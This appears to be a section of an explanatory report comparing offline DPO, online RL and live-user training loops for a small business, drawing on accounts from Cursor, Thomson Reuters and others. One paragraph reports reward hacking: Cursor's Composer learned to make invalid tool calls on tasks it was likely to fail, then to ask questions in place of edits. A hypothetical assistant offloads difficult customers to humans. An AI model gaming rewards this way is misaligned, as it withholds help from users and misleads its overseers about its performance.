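The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

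Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Record how users respond to the current model, over billions of tokens.
2. Turn those responses into rewards.
3. Update the weights.
4. Run a set of tests, and stop if the new version is clearly worse.
5. Release the new version and start again.

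Here, customers' requests replace the training prompts, and the production service generates the outputs. The company has to link each customer's reaction to the exact output and model version that prompted it. It also needs tests fast enough to run before every release, and a way to replace the model several times a day. Short rounds keep the data close to on-policy. For Tab, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

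In a live comparison with the previous version, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are useful for a company with Cursor's traffic, but the shop could hardly detect them. If 20% of its customers sent a dissatisfied follow-up and a new model lowered this to 19.4%, detecting the change reliably would take about 140,000 conversations, or 15 months at 300 a day.

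Live rewards can also go wrong in ways a test wouldn't reveal. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The policy then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward. Similarly, a shop that rated only the chats its assistant finished could teach it to pass difficult customers to a human.

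Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to notice, because they complain when the product stops helping them. That is probably true of broken code, but less so of a wrong refund deadline, because customers can't tell it is wrong.

### Other companies and the limits of their accounts

Lorica describes several smaller or simpler efforts. A small data-science group at C3 AI, a business software company, trained a model on the company's own programming system, which public training data don't cover. Searching the documentation had given a pass rate of only 11% on the company's internal coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond. Cisco continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size the shop might use, on billions of tokens about cybersecurity. Reddit built a moderation model with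 Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies the starting model and the training infrastructure.

All these companies describe projects that worked. A team that spent six months on an online system and then went back to DPO has little reason to write about it, so accounts like these probably make online training look easier and more rewarding than it is.

The companies also seldom run both methods on the same problem. Thomson Reuters used DPO and online training in sequence, and Cursor's report on Composer 2 covers only online training. Some of the comparisons also favour the companies that ran them. In Thomson Reuters' blind test with human experts, its model, Thomson, could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had the open web. This makes the test a poor measure of the training method, although it is a fair test of the product.

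### The engineering work, item by item

The accounts are more reliable about which parts a team has to build. The table compares these parts for offline DPO, online training, and a loop with live users.

| Work | Offline DPO | Online training | Live loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Write or collect pairs, filter them and choose the mixture | Collect prompts, and build test copies of any tools | Log each reply with the user's response |
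| Generation engine | Run it before training, or not at all with existing pairs | Keep it running and update its weights | Use the production service |
| Scorer | Label each pair once, and correct mistakes before training | Score every new answer during training | Turn users' behaviour into rewards |
| Monitoring | Watch the training curves and read sample replies | Also look for exploited rewards and failed services | Also watch for changes in how customers use the product |
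| Evaluation | Test checkpoints | Test checkpoints | Test every release, then compare versions on live traffic |

The data pipeline can be the largest part of an offline project. Chen and colleagues generated questions from the company's documents, collected answers from several models, and had a judge with access to the source document compare the answers. They then searched for the best mixture of datasets. Like online training, this work needs a generator and a judge, but the team can inspect the results before training starts.

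Online training has more faults that produce no error message. Chen and colleagues found two in NeMo-RL, the Nvidia training library they used. Its generation engines shared a random seed, which could make the answers in a group identical. In conversations with several turns, the library also grouped answers by their full history, which was different for each answer, so every answer was alone in its group and had an advantage of zero. In both cases, a run could use expensive GPUs for days while the model learned very little. The faults didn't affect single-turn tasks, so a shop that starts with single replies wouldn't run into them.

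Scorers can also fail unnoticed. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for tone, for an average of 0.7. If the tone judge times out and the software ignores the missing score, the average rises to 0.9, and training reinforces the reply because of the timeout. Chen and colleagues replace the missing score with the average tone score of the other replies in the group, and give less weight to groups with many missing scores.

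They also check each judge for noise before using it. The judge scores the same reply several times, and the team compares the spread of those scores with the spread of scores across different replies. If the two are similar, the reward is mostly noise. The shop could run this test in an afternoon, and it would be just as useful for choosing preference pairs for DPO.

Evaluation takes about the same work with offline and online methods. Thomson Reuters reduced this work by using only 10% to 15% of the examples from each public benchmark, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, so that it could test many checkpoints for lost abilities.

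### What libraries and services take over

Libraries such as TRL provide the training loop, including the loss, the reference model and the checkpoints. For DPO, this covers most of the code a small team would otherwise write, leaving mainly the work of preparing the preference pairs and testing the result. TRL also has a GRPO trainer that can use vLLM to generate answers, but the team must supply the reward function and keep the extra components running.

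More ambitious projects need features that their libraries lack. Thomson Reuters added 28 extensions to NeMo-RL, as well as its own environments and rewards. Cognition, which makes coding agents, switched to very low-precision numbers to speed up generation. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports two to three times the throughput, but Cognition first had to change the algorithm to handle the larger mismatch between the training and generation engines.

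Managed services take over the hardware as well. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers write a training loop for SFT or reinforcement learning, which Together then runs. For DPO, the company sells a ready-made job that the customer only has to launch. This difference suggests that DPO is much easier to standardise, because preference pairs look similar in any business, while every online project has its own scorer and sometimes its own tools.

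Google's OpenRL divides the work in a similar way, but runs on the customer's own machines. Anthony (2026) reports in *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* that it provides a training service for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that share work under common management software. Infrastructure engineers look after the cluster, and researchers write the reinforcement learning loop. Google released a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. OpenRL should suit a company that already has such a cluster and people to run it.

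These descriptions come from companies that sell or promote the tools, so a team should try a small job before committing to one. The shop could upload 500 preference pairs to a managed DPO service and run GRPO on 100 customer questions, then record how many hours its staff spend on each. No service can determine whether a reply has the right refund deadline or a suitable tone, so the shop has to write those checks and collect the test questions itself. It can use the same checks and questions with either method.
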